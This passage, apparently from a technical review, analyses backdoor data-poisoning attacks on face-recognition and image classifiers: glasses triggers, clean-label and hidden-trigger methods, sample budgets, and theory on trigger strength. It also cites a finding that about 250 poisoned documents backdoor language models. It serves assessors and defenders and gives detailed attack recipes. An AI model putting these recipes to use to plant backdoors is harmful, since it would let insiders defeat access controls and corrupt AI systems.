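Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes. Area can't fully explain this, because the cartoon and the random pattern both cover the entire image and still needed very different blend ratios. The random pattern changes from one pixel to the next, so much of it may cancel out in the convolutional layers, as random noise does, while the cartoon's large shapes remain. This is a guess based on how such layers work, and it may not hold for other networks. On a pre-trained network, the random pattern needed far fewer samples than the cartoon, though the two were tested at different blend ratios.

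An insider who wants to hide thin frames in the poisoned samples needs about ten times as many samples, which gives a reviewer of the training data more chances to find a poisoned one. Hiding large tinted lenses takes almost no extra samples.

### What the model learns

Suppose 57 poisoned samples show 57 people in the same sunglasses, all labelled as the head of IT. The network could memorise 57 separate exceptions, much as it memorises an input-instance key, or it could learn a single association between the sunglasses and the head of IT. Each poisoned sample pushes the parameters towards that association. Adjustments that depend on individual faces differ between samples and conflict with the correctly labelled photographs of the same people. The sunglasses are the only shared feature that predicts the label, so the network tends to learn the association with them.

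A rough calculation shows why a pattern that is faint in training can still work when it is strong in use. Suppose the network scores a face's true name above the target label by a margin m, and the pattern adds α · c to the target label's score, where c is the network's sensitivity to the pattern. To fit a poisoned sample using the pattern, training has to make c larger than m / α_train. In use, the pattern then adds more than m · (α_test / α_train). For a cartoon trained at 0.02 and shown at 0.2, that is more than ten times the margin. Real networks do not add up evidence so simply, and margins differ from face to face, but the results in the table go in the direction the calculation predicts.

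The calculation fails if the network fits the poisoned samples without using the pattern. This may be what happened with the 57 faint black frames. A large network can memorise 57 faces with false labels, and a thin, semi-transparent frame may be harder to pick out than the faces themselves. The model would then fit its training set perfectly but ignore the glasses on a new face. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they could have done so by showing the model the poisoned photographs without the frames. A model that had memorised the faces would still give the target label.

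Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, ran a test of this kind on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They kept the correct labels on the poisoned images but altered the images to make them hard to classify. Throughout training, they measured the model's error on these images with and without the trigger. The error stayed high without the trigger, but with it the error was about as low as on clean images, and often lower. The model had learned to classify the poisoned images from the trigger rather than from what they showed.

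Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) provide further evidence in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed the labels of those images to a single class, and trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. The more images with the square a model had trained on, the more strongly it gave the attacker's label to other images with the square. Its outputs on images without the square did not change. One would expect this if the poisoned samples teach the model one shared feature and change nothing else.

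The model learns the pattern roughly as the training images show it. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) found that attacks with a fixed trigger weaken when its appearance or position in use differs from that in training. Turner and colleagues saw a related effect when the training procedure randomly flipped and cropped the images, as many procedures do. A trigger in one corner became almost useless, but a version in all four corners worked even better than it did without the flips and crops. A stronger version of the pattern in the same place, however, helps the attacker. Glasses have an advantage as triggers because face-recognition systems usually align each face before classifying it, which puts the glasses in about the same place every time.

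### Whether a planted feature differs from a natural one

If a backdoor is a feature that predicts a label, it resembles the other features the model learns. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can tell a planted feature from a natural one without further assumptions about the data or the attack. Many defences treat poisoned samples as outliers, an idea from robust statistics. The guarantees in that field depend on knowing the shape of the genuine data, for example that it roughly follows a bell curve, and nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

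Khaddaj and colleagues support the argument with two examples from ImageNet. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats and kept the correct label, "cat". The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Cats can wear hats, so the training set was plausible, and it is not obvious that a detector should flag it. In the other example, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a tennis ball to a photograph was enough to make the model predict "tennis ball".

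An access system could acquire the same weakness by accident. If only one employee wears large purple glasses, every training photograph showing such glasses is labeled with her name, and the model may learn to identify her by them. A visitor in similar glasses might then pass as her, even though every label is correct.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something. It may assume that poisoned samples form a separate cluster inside the network, that the trigger is small, that training on poisoned samples does not help the model with clean ones, or that common features are enough for good accuracy. Each assumption gives an attacker something to violate. Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains a red square". Let g(j) be the model's average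 output on unseen examples with the feature when exactly j training examples have it. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

s(j) = g(j + 1) − g(j)

The assumption is that if p training examples contain the trigger, then at some fixed fraction of p the trigger is stronger, by a positive amount δ, than every other feature that occurs in p examples. The justification is that a successful attack raises g from a low value at j = 0 to a high one at j = p, so the slope must be steep somewhere in between.

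This reasoning shows that a steep point exists, but not where it is or that no natural feature is steeper. In eight experiments, they measured how well estimated strength separated poisoned from clean examples, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Seven scored between 97.0 and 99.9, but the eighth, with wrong labels on 5% of the images, scored 60.9. Half the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. When they trained on 30% of the data instead of 50%, the score rose to 99.34. A defender who does not know how many samples the attacker added would not know which fraction to use.

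Khaddaj and colleagues also answer the objection that a natural feature might be stronger than the planted one. They say the natural feature would then make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to flag the planted one first. This answer is reasonable for someone who only wants to keep intruders out, because purple glasses that let an intruder in are a problem whether or not anyone planned the effect. It is less helpful to an investigator who needs to know whether a colleague tampered with the data.

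The argument of Khaddaj and colleagues is also weaker for faces than for cats in hats. The owner of a face-recognition system knows that all the photographs under one name should show the same person. The poisoned samples of Chen and colleagues break that rule, and a reviewer can see this without knowing about the pattern. To show that wrong labels can expose poisoning, Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set in which 100 of 50,000 images were poisoned. The 300 images whose labels fitted worst included about 20 of the poisoned ones, and their labels were plainly wrong. The argument is no longer weakened in this way if the attacker can plant a pattern without false labels.

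### When the labels must look right

Clean-label attacks use poisoned training examples whose labels are correct. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) treats the choice between wrong and correct labels as a main division among backdoor attacks, because it affects how easily a defender can detect an attack and which defences can work.

Putting the pattern only on photographs that already belong to the target class works badly. On CIFAR-10, Turner and colleagues found that a wrong-label attack was very successful with about 75 poisoned images out of 50,000. With correct labels, the same trigger was ineffective below 300 images. Even when they put it on 1,250 of the target class's 5,000 images, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. Correct labels weaken the attack because training adjusts the parameters mainly in response to errors,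 and there are hardly any errors for the pattern to correct. If the photographs show the head of IT in purple sunglasses and are labelled with his own name, the network can recognise his face and gains little from the sunglasses. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, give the same explanation for text, where the content of each poisoned sample already fits its label.

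Turner and colleagues therefore made the images harder to classify before adding the trigger. In their more effective method, the attacker takes a correctly labelled image x with label y and looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

L is the error of a separate model the attacker has trained, and ε limits the alteration so that the label still looks right to a person. ε was 300 for the whole image, or about 5.4 levels for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image if spread evenly. With 75 altered images, the success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes. Altered images worked far better than unaltered ones, but worse than wrong labels.

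The alteration has to leave misleading evidence in the image, not just remove evidence. Turner and colleagues tried adding random noise to the poisoned images instead. A little noise improved the attack, but a lot made it fail. They explain that a model trained on very noisy images learns to use the trigger when there is no other evidence. In an actual attack, the trigger appears on a clear photograph of something else, so the model has to follow the trigger despite strong evidence for another label.

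They also combined altered images with a fainter trigger. As in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, making the trigger fully visible during the attack compensated for its faintness in training. Wherever the faint trigger alone succeeded more than 20% of the time, the fully visible one raised the rate to nearly 100%. The combined attack needed at least 300 poisoned images.

### Hiding the pattern from the training set

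A reviewer who finds every label correct might still notice the same pattern in several photographs. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, removed this clue as well. Their method extends feature collision, which Shafahi and colleagues had used to reach a single image. Let t be a genuine photograph from the target class, s̃ a photograph from another class with the pattern on it, and φ the network's features. The attacker looks for the image z that minimises

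‖φ(z) − φ(s̃)‖² subject to every value in z staying within ε of its value in t

The network therefore treats z much like an image with the pattern, although the pattern appears nowhere in the training set. Saha and colleagues repeated the calculation with different source images and pattern positions so that the backdoor would work on new images.

In their main experiment, they retrained the last layer of a pre-trained network to separate two ImageNet classes. With 100 correctly labeled poisoned images added to 800 clean images of the target class, 56.3% of new images with the pattern received the target label. When the poisoned images instead had wrong labels and a visible pattern, the rate was 57.6%. With 400 poisoned images, the rates were 78.6% and 77.7%, respectively. These differences are much smaller than the variation between pairs of classes, so using correct labels hardly weakened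 the attack here.

The result does not transfer well to a door's access system, which has many identities and where the attacker may want the pattern to work for anybody. With 20 classes and 400 poisoned images, Saha and colleagues reached 69.3% when the pattern had to work on one chosen class, but only 30.7% when it had to work on all of them. When they retrained three layers instead of one in the two-class task, the success rate fell from 49.6% to 35.4%. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) report in *Sleeper Agent* that the method is ineffective against networks trained from scratch, as DeepID was. Their own attack succeeds against such networks by matching gradients, the technique that *Witches' Brew* applied to single images. They also select which images to poison and retrain the attacker's model while preparing them.

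### What correct labels cost now

Khaddaj and colleagues compared attacks that use wrong labels with attacks that use correct ones, on one dataset and one type of network. They measured accuracy on images with the trigger, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The models' clean accuracy was about 87%. The lowest possible accuracy with the trigger is roughly 10%, because a tenth of the test images actually belong to the target class. At a poisoning ratio of 5%, two attacks with wrong labels reduced accuracy to 12.92% and 10.67%. With correct labels, the adversarially altered images of Turner and colleagues reduced it to 41.89%, and a version without adversarial alterations reduced it only to 71.68%.

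Researchers have since reduced this drawback by choosing more carefully which images to poison. In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) start from ordinary blending with correct labels, which had a success rate of 53.41% when they poisoned a random 1% of CIFAR-10. They then used a model trained in advance to find images that it repeatedly classified correctly and later misclassified. Poisoning those images raised the rate to 71.05%. When they also considered which wrong classes the model predicted for the images, the rate reached 84.88%. This selection serves the same purpose as Turner's alterations, since a model is more likely to rely on the pattern when an image is hard to classify, but it changes the photographs only by adding the pattern.

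Their results for a pasted patch are harder to interpret. Selection raised the success rate to 82.13%, but the rate with randomly selected images is 37.24% in one table and 20.47% in another, for what appears to be the same setting. The improvement is large either way. Their selection method achieved a success rate of 96.12% with only two poisoned images when applied to Narcissus, an existing clean-label attack.

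Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, changed the pattern instead. They compute it from a formula, without training a model of their own or using other data. They report a 95.72% success rate on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images and a pattern that changes each pixel by at most 10 of the 255 brightness levels, and more than 83% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with 0.4% of the data poisoned. Assessors can therefore no longer safely rely on the general rule that clean-label backdoors need more samples.

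These attacks still constrain the attacker. Yang and colleagues' pattern comes from a formula, and Wu and colleagues' selection method requires access to candidate images and a model trained on them. Chen's insider needed neither and could use glasses from a shop. The clean-label results above all come from photographs of objects and animals, so they don't show whether 20 correctly labelled photographs could make ordinary glasses work as a backdoor key in a face-recognition system.

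In face recognition, unlike CIFAR-10, an attacker who labels images correctly may have few to work with, because they must be photographs of the head of IT himself. An attacker who mislabels images can put the glasses on anyone. The 2017 dataset had about 470 photographs per person on average, and a company may have far fewer. If most of the head of IT's photographs contain the pattern, the model may stop recognising him without it. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every image of the target class, the model misclassified all clean images of that class. At a door, this would lock out the head of IT, who would report the fault.

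## How many poisoned samples each strategy needs

Chen and colleagues report their poisoned samples as a share of the whole training set. Of about 600,000 images, five samples are 0.0008% and 57 are 0.0095%. These percentages are misleadingly small because the attacker gives every poisoned sample the same label, and the samples make up a larger share of that label's images.

### Shares of the target's own photographs

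The 600,000 images show 1,283 people, an average of about 468 each. If the target has that many images, five added samples make up about 1% of the images labelled as the target, and 57 make up about 11%. With 577 samples, the number at which every pair of glasses worked, more than half of the images labelled as the target show somebody else.

| Poisoned samples | Share of all images | Share of images under the target's name | Expected uses per training round |
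|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0008% | 1.1% | 1.0 |
| 57 | 0.0095% | 10.9% | 9.8 |
| 115 | 0.019% | 19.7% | 17.8 |
| 577 | 0.096% | 55.2% | 49.7 |
| 1,154 | 0.19% | 71.1% | 64.0 |

The last column is calculated from the 90 images per person that Chen and colleagues used in each training round. If training draws poisoned samples in the same way as genuine ones, a target with 468 genuine photographs and five poisoned ones contributes about one poisoned image per round. Over 450 rounds, the network trains on poisoned images about 430 times, or about 86 times per poisoned sample, which gives it many chances to learn the false label.

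These figures assume that the target has an average number of photographs, although the class sizes were very uneven. They also assume that all 600,000 images were available for training, but Chen and colleagues set some aside for testing and for making poisoned samples, so the true shares are somewhat higher. Chen and colleagues don't say how the poisoned samples entered the draw, so the last column assumes that training treated them like any others. The total of 430 may be too high, because the researchers kept the version of the network with the best test accuracy, which may have come before round 450.

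The effect of a given number of poisoned samples could depend heavily on the size of the target class. The smallest classes had 100 images, ten of them reserved for testing. In such a class, five poisoned samples would be about 5% of the training images and 57 would be about 39%. In a class with 2,000 training images, the shares would be 0.25% and 2.8%. Chen and colleagues picked the target at random in each of their ten input-instance runs and succeeded every time, so class size did not prevent the five-sample attack in those runs. They do not report how class size affected the pattern attacks.

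A company may have only 20 photographs of each employee. Five poisoned samples would then make up a fifth of the head of IT's images, and 57 would make up almost three quarters, enough that anyone who opened his folder would probably notice them. Even in the 2017 dataset, a reviewer who looked at 20 random images under an average target's name would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of 57 poisoned samples, but about a 20% chance of finding at least one of five. If the reviewer drew the 20 images from the whole dataset instead, the chance of finding any of the 57 would be about 0.2%.

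### Why percentages from other datasets do not transfer

In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) replaced 10% of the images in one class with mislabelled images that carried a pattern. On a dataset with five kinds of flower, this was between 67 and 98 images, or roughly 2% of the training set. With 1,283 classes instead of five, 10% of an average class would be less than 0.01% of the training set.

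Poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 takes 500 images, a tenth of the number in one class. Poisoning 1% of the face dataset would take 6,000 images, about 13 times as many as the average person has in it. A tenth of the average person's images is only about 50. By that measure, the 57 samples Chen and colleagues used are an ordinary number for a pattern attack rather than a remarkably small one.

The poisoned share of the target class does not predict an attack's success on its own either. Truong and colleagues kept it at 10% while they varied the pattern and the network. Several combinations succeeded more than 60% of the time, but others did much worse. On the flower images, NasNet-Mobile resisted the attacks far better than the other two networks, NasNet and ResNet-50.

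High success rates with many poisoned samples are also weak evidence of the minimum an attacker needs. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, put a white square on 5%, 10% or 20% of the images in small training sets of digits and clothing and relabelled those images. Across three simple kinds of classifier, success rates were 96.67% to 100% in every case. But the smallest poisoned set was 400 images out of 8,000, and each class had only about 800 genuine images. About a third of the images with the target label were therefore already poisoned, so success had almost no room to rise with more samples.

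Similarly, five samples may not be the minimum for an input-instance key. Chen and colleagues report no runs with fewer than five, and all of their runs succeeded, so one or two samples might also be enough. A single mislabelled photograph therefore can't be assumed harmless.

### When most of the network comes from clean data

Chen and colleagues repeated the digital attacks on the pre-trained VGG-Face network. They trained only its last layer on poisoned data, for 50 rounds rather than 450. This made the attack harder with some keys but not others.

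| Key | DeepID, trained from scratch | VGG-Face, last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 5 samples, 100% success | 5 samples, 100% |
| Random pattern, blended at 0.2 in training and 0.5 in use | 115 samples, 97.43% | 11 samples, 99.86% |
| Cartoon, blended at 0.05 in training and 0.2 in use | 230 samples, 95.70% | 1,154 samples, 92.70% |
| Medium purple sunglasses, opaque in training | 57 samples, about 90% | 230 samples, 93.13% |
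| The same sunglasses, faint in training | 57 samples, above 90% | 1,154 samples, 95.12% |

The input-instance attack needed no more poisoned samples than on DeepID. Training used the five copies fewer than 50 times in total if it drew samples evenly. The random pattern worked with 11 samples, about 2% of an average target's images. The cartoon and sunglasses patterns needed several times as many samples as on DeepID.

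Chen and colleagues say the faint sunglasses need ten times as many poisoned samples on VGG-Face (577) as on DeepID (57). But with 577 samples, the attack succeeded only 85.44% of the time. The next number they report is 1,154, so passing 90% takes between ten and twenty times as many samples as on DeepID.

A likely reason for the differences is that the last layer can only use the features that the clean layers compute. Training on photographs of celebrities favours features that change little when someone puts on sunglasses. A faint pair of sunglasses may then barely affect the features, so the last layer needs many examples to learn the difference. That training presumably included no faces overlaid with random coloured pixels, so the clean layers did not learn to ignore them. The same pattern may therefore change the features of every photograph in a similar way, which a single layer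 can learn from a few samples. Chen and colleagues did not measure the features, so this explanation is a guess.

An assessor could test the guess without poisoning anything. They could run ordinary photographs through the pre-trained network with and without a candidate pattern, then measure how far the features move and whether they move in the same direction each time. Patterns that cause a large, consistent change would be the most worrying.

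A company that builds on a clean pre-trained network thus gets some protection against ordinary sunglasses in digital tests, but none against a single mislabelled photograph in the final training set. It may even be more vulnerable to some patterns than if it had trained its own network, but this is uncertain because Chen and colleagues did not test 11 samples of the random pattern on DeepID.

### When a stronger pattern weakens the attack

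The number of poisoned samples needed also depends on how strong the pattern is in them. An attacker can often control this strength in the training data but not during the attack, since a pair of glasses looks the same when worn however faint it was in the training images. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) study mathematically which training strength makes the attack most successful when the strength during the attack is fixed.

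Flynn and colleagues model two classes whose inputs follow bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, centred on μ and −μ. The attacker takes a fraction φ of the training set, all from one class, adds α · v to each input and switches its label. Here v is the direction of the pattern and α is its strength in training. The linear classifier gives input x the score θᵀx and is trained to keep both its errors and its weights θ small. They assume that the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of samples, and that the pattern has almost no overlap with the difference between the classes.

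How strongly the trained classifier responds to the pattern depends on the average of vᵀθ, which they write as h_v. When training minimises the squared error, they prove that

h_v(α) ≈ aα / (b + cα²)

where a, b and c are positive and do not depend on α. The response is zero when there is no pattern. It rises at first, peaks at α = √(b/c), and then falls. A very strong pattern makes the poisoned samples easy to classify, so even a small weight on the pattern is enough to fit them. In use, the pattern is no stronger than before, and the small weight may no longer change the answer. For other common measures of error, they prove that a peak exists and that the response falls back towards zero for very strong patterns.

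Experiments tested the result on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned, which is about 9% of the images with the target label. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, followed the theory closely. A deep network, ResNet-18, also showed a peak when the pattern was a 2 × 2 pixel patch and the results were averaged over 25 runs. The proofs do not cover deep networks or more than two classes.

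The 2017 experiments show a similar effect. With 1,154 poisoned samples and the random pattern blended at a ratio of 0.1 in testing, training at 0.1 gave a success rate of 44.90%, while training at 0.2 gave only 14.17%. With 115 samples and a test ratio of 0.5, training at 0.2 did better, giving 97.43% compared with 68.88% for training at 0.1.

Both results are compatible with the theory. Flynn and colleagues give the attack success rate as

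Φ((α_test · h_v − h_μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, α_test is the pattern's strength in use, h_μ is the classifier's response to the genuine difference between the classes, and σ is the spread of its scores. A stronger training pattern raises h_μ, because the poisoned samples then interfere less with learning the genuine difference. That works against the attacker. If α_test is small, the increase in h_μ counts for more and the best training strength is lower. If α_test is large, the response to the pattern dominates and the attacker can gain by training with a stronger one. This reasoning ignores changes in σ.

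In the formula for the peak, c is roughly proportional to φ when φ is small, so the strength at which h_v peaks is roughly proportional to 1/√φ. An attacker with fewer samples should therefore make the pattern in them stronger. The results for the random pattern shown at 0.2 also fit this: the stronger training pattern did better with 115 samples (53.74% to 38.48%), while the weaker one did better with 577 (85.92% to 75.02%).

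The results for the cartoon do not follow the same order. When the cartoon was shown at 0.1, the fainter training pattern did better with 115 and 577 samples but worse with 230, by around ten points each time. Chen and colleagues do not report repeated runs for these settings, so gaps of that size may come from chance differences in training. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 31-point gap between 44.90% and 14.17%. Blending also differs from the theory because it makes the face fainter as it makes the pattern stronger.

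Flynn and colleagues also prove that, in their model, clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training pattern, because strongly marked samples disturb the rest of the classifier less. Chen and colleagues tested two training strengths for each of two patterns at four sample counts, and clean accuracy was higher with the stronger pattern in all eight comparisons. An attacker who hides the pattern better in the training images therefore does slightly more damage to the model's ordinary performance, but the differences were mostly below half a percentage point, so an owner would hardly notice them.

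### How many samples a stronger pattern saves

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) examines how strong a pattern has to be when the attacker can poison only a small share of the data. Unlike Flynn and colleagues, Seddik and Seddik make the pattern equally strong in training and in use. In the glasses example, the attacker puts opaque glasses in the poisoned photographs and wears equally opaque ones at the door.

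They also use two bell-shaped classes, and the attacker moves a fraction π of one class by α · v and relabels it. Their classifier is a single artificial neuron with the output

f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second squares the part of the input that lies along a direction u, which the paper calls the feature direction. The paper compares a version of the model without the squared term, which represents a network with fixed features, with one in which u has adapted to the pattern, which represents a network that learns its features.

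With fixed features, training gives the pattern a weight proportional to πα. When the attacker uses the pattern, the input changes by α in the pattern's direction, so the score moves in proportion to πα². To keep the success rate constant as π falls, α must grow as 1/√π.

With learned features, training gives the squared term a weight β proportional to πα². When the pattern is present, the square is proportional to α². The pattern therefore shifts the score by an amount proportional to πα⁴, so α only has to grow as 1/π^(1/4) to keep the shift constant as π falls.

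If the attacker can place only one hundredth as many samples in a training set of the same size, the pattern must be 10 times stronger with fixed features but only about 3.2 times stronger with learned features. Doubling the pattern's strength cuts the required share of poisoned data to a quarter with fixed features and to a sixteenth with learned features. Seddik and Seddik conclude that an auditor who relies on estimates for linear models will underestimate an attacker who targets a modern network.

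Seddik and Seddik assume that the network has already learned the pattern. They set u to the direction that responds most to it instead of deriving u from training. When they trained u as well, its overlap with the pattern was 0.6 to 0.95 of the maximum, so the assumption is fairly reasonable. They also assume unlimited training data and a pattern unrelated to the difference between the classes.

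The main experiments are only a partly independent test of the theory because they used artificial data. Each training set had 10,000 points drawn from bell-shaped distributions, with means and spreads estimated from pairs of classes in CIFAR-10 and two collections of small greyscale images, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The required pattern strengths followed the two predicted laws for poisoned shares from 1% to 36%. With the MNIST values, a poisoned share of 1% and a strength of 1, the attack's success rate was 97% with learned features and 15% without. In a further test on a neural network, the version that learned its features needed a weaker pattern at every poisoned share tested. Applying the law to a poisoned share of 0.01% in a face dataset is still an extrapolation.

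The 2017 results do not show which of the two laws holds. When Chen and colleagues used the random pattern at strength 0.1 in both training and use, 1,154 samples gave 44.90%. At 0.2 in both, 115 samples gave 53.74%. Doubling the strength therefore cut the number of samples by more than ten times, which seems closer to the sixteenfold saving of learned features than to the fourfold saving of fixed ones. But if training drew 90 images per person in each round, poisoned samples made up about 64 of the target's 90 images in the first case and 18 in the second. Measured by poisoned images per round, the saving would be at least 3.6 times, which is compatible with either law.

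VGG-Face is a rough comparison because its first 37 layers stayed fixed. The cartoon and the sunglasses needed more samples on it than on DeepID, which fits the theory. The random pattern would be an exception if 11 samples would have failed on DeepID. That would still be consistent with the theory, because the required strength also depends on the pattern's size relative to the ordinary variation in the features, which may differ between the two networks.

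The two theories agree about which patterns are cheapest, although Seddik and Seddik's wording obscures it. Flynn and colleagues find that the most effective pattern lies in the direction in which ordinary inputs vary least. Seddik and Seddik write that a direction with large variation is cheaper for the attacker, but in their formula the required strength is proportional to 1/T, with

T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

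Here Σ describes the variation within each class. T is largest where the variation is smallest, so their formula agrees with Flynn and colleagues. But the experiments in the paper that presents the formula used the direction of greatest variation, which needs the most poisoned samples according to the formula.

Evidence from deep networks is mixed. Flynn and colleagues saw the predicted effect with ResNet-18. Truong and colleagues had earlier built a pattern from directions of low variation, but simple squares worked better on both the flower images and CIFAR-10, and a wave pattern also worked better on CIFAR-10. The researchers set each pattern's strength by how visible it was, so their comparison does not test the prediction directly.

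Making the glasses more opaque reduces the number of poisoned samples needed, but only until they are fully opaque. After that, an insider who can place only six photographs instead of 57 would have to choose a larger or more distinctive pair.

### Both strategies under equal limits

The 2017 results suggest that a backdoor keyed to a single input needs far fewer poisoned samples than one keyed to a pattern, but Chen and colleagues used different numbers of samples for the two. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* compared the strategies under the same conditions, though only for clean-label attacks.

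The benchmark allowed every attack to change each value in a poisoned image by at most 8 of 255 levels. The pattern attacks could also add a 5 × 5 pixel patch to the image that the model was meant to misclassify. In one setting, the victim retrained the last layer of a pre-trained network on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the other, the victim trained a network from scratch on all 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. Each success rate is an average over 100 trials with randomly chosen images and classes.

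| Attack | Key | Last layer retrained, attacker knows the network | Last layer retrained, attacker does not know it | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | one input | 22.0% | 7.0% | 1.33% |
| Convex Polytope | one input | 33.0% | 7.0% | 0.67% |
| Bullseye Polytope | one input | 85.0% | 8.5% | 2.33% |
| Gradient matching | one input | not tested | not tested | 26.0% |
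| Adversarially altered images | pattern | 5.0% | 6.5% | 1.00% |
| Hidden trigger | pattern | 10.0% | 9.5% | 2.67% |

Convex Polytope surrounds the chosen input with several poisoned images, so that the input's features are a weighted average of the images' features. Bullseye Polytope is a later variant. *Witches' Brew* uses gradient matching. The pattern attacks come from Turner and colleagues and from Saha and colleagues.

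With equal budgets and a known network, every single-input attack beat both pattern attacks. The gap was larger on TinyImageNet, which has more classes. Bullseye Polytope succeeded every time there, while neither pattern attack succeeded more than 3% of the time. This supports the idea that a single input is an easier target than a pattern. On CIFAR-10, the advantage disappeared when the attacker did not know the network, and all five attacks tested succeeded between 6.5% and 9.5% of the time. When the victim trained from scratch, only gradient matching did much better than the other attacks.

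The same researchers had first reproduced each attack in conditions close to those of its original paper. Success rates there were much higher: 92% for feature collision with 50 poisoned images, 88% for Convex Polytope with five, 86% for altered images with 500, and 69% for hidden triggers with 800. Training with random flips and crops reduced feature collision to 51% and Convex Polytope to about 19%. Anyone assessing a claim that five images are enough should therefore check how the victim trained the model.

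The benchmark also tested whether a percentage is a good measure of the attacker's budget. It kept the poisoned share at 1% and changed the size of the training set, and with it the number of poisoned images. Success rates changed considerably but followed no consistent trend, and the curves for feature collision and Convex Polytope crossed. A ranking of attacks at one dataset size may therefore not hold at another.

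These results don't cover the insider described in 2017, who can write false labels. The limit of 8 levels and the requirement for correct labels rule out that insider's simplest method, so the low rates in the table don't show that a company is safe if it lets one person label its data.

The results for pattern attacks are also out of date. Yang and colleagues' checkerboard pattern succeeded more than 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 20 images, compared with 1.00% and 2.67% with 500 images in the benchmark. The figures are not directly comparable because Yang and colleagues allowed slightly larger changes and did not confine the pattern to a small patch, but the improvement is far larger than those differences would suggest.

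Older clean-label attacks remain weak at small budgets. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) measures their budgets as the share of the target class that is poisoned. With a tenth of the class poisoned, two of them, SIG and CL, had success rates of only 48.18% and 1.78%, so the main experiments poisoned half the class. Testing a defence at that budget gives little evidence of how well it works against an attacker who has 20 effective images.

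### Whether the number grows with the training set

Collecting more photographs can protect a company only if the attack's success depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, rather than the number of poisoned samples.

For language models, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. They planted a backdoor that makes the model's output useless, in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on more clean text, but 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well.

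Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment on a face classifier. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, comes closer to the subject. Image patterns that did poorly with 1% of the data poisoned worked reliably at about 5%. But the number of poisoned samples rose along with the share, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

Theory partly supports the idea that a backdoor needs a constant number of poisoned samples. In Manoj and Blum's account, the number sufficient for a backdoor does not grow with the amount of clean data. Seddik and Seddik offer their result as a possible mechanism for the finding of Souly and colleagues, but their law does not predict a constant number. The poisoned share of the training data was about 22 times smaller for the largest language model than for the smallest. Even with learned features, the law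 would require a pattern about 2.2 times stronger to compensate, but Souly and colleagues needed no such increase. The law also assumes unlimited data, so it describes only the share of samples that are poisoned, not their number.

Face classifiers differ from language models in that enrolling more people does not change the poisoned share of the target's images when each training round uses 90 images per person. If a company grew from 1,000 to 10,000 employees, 57 poisoned samples under one manager's name would make up the same share of that manager's images. Adding genuine photographs of the manager would reduce that share, and training would use each poisoned sample less often.

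To test whether extra photographs would protect a particular system, an assessor can plant a fixed number of poisoned samples in a copy of the training set and retrain several times, first with more employees and then with more photographs of the target. If neither change affects the attack's success rate, the company should focus on controlling who can add and label photographs rather than collecting more.

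## What happens at the camera and in a complete recognition system

Besides editing image files, Chen and colleagues tested pattern keys with two pairs of real glasses, black sunglasses and red-framed reading glasses. They used the 50 unedited photographs of five friends that had also served as input-instance keys.

### Real glasses on faces new to the model

For each test, they set aside one friend's five photographs in one pair of glasses and used the other four friends' 20 photographs in the same pair as poisoned samples. They then added between 0 and 180 edited samples, made by blending a picture of the real glasses into faces from the video dataset. The tested friend's face was in neither group, so the model could not succeed by memorising it.

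With the sunglasses, DeepID gave the target label to all five photographs of two of the friends once there were 40 poisoned samples, 20 of them edited. Success rates for the other three friends stayed below 100% even with 200 samples. The reading glasses worked less well, as in the digital tests. With 80 samples, at least one of each friend's five photographs got the target label. In some of the photographs that worked, the friend had turned so far that little more than the side of the glasses was visible. Success rates were higher when the glasses in the edited samples were opaque, and 20 to 40 samples were then enough for a working backdoor.

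The pre-trained VGG-Face network gave no extra protection. With the reading glasses, one friend reached a 100% attack success rate on VGG-Face with only the 20 real photographs, while 200 samples were not enough to reach that rate on DeepID. With opaque glasses in the edited samples, another friend reached 80% with 40 samples on VGG-Face but only 40% with 200 on DeepID. In the digital tests, however, VGG-Face had needed several times as many samples as DeepID for the sunglasses.

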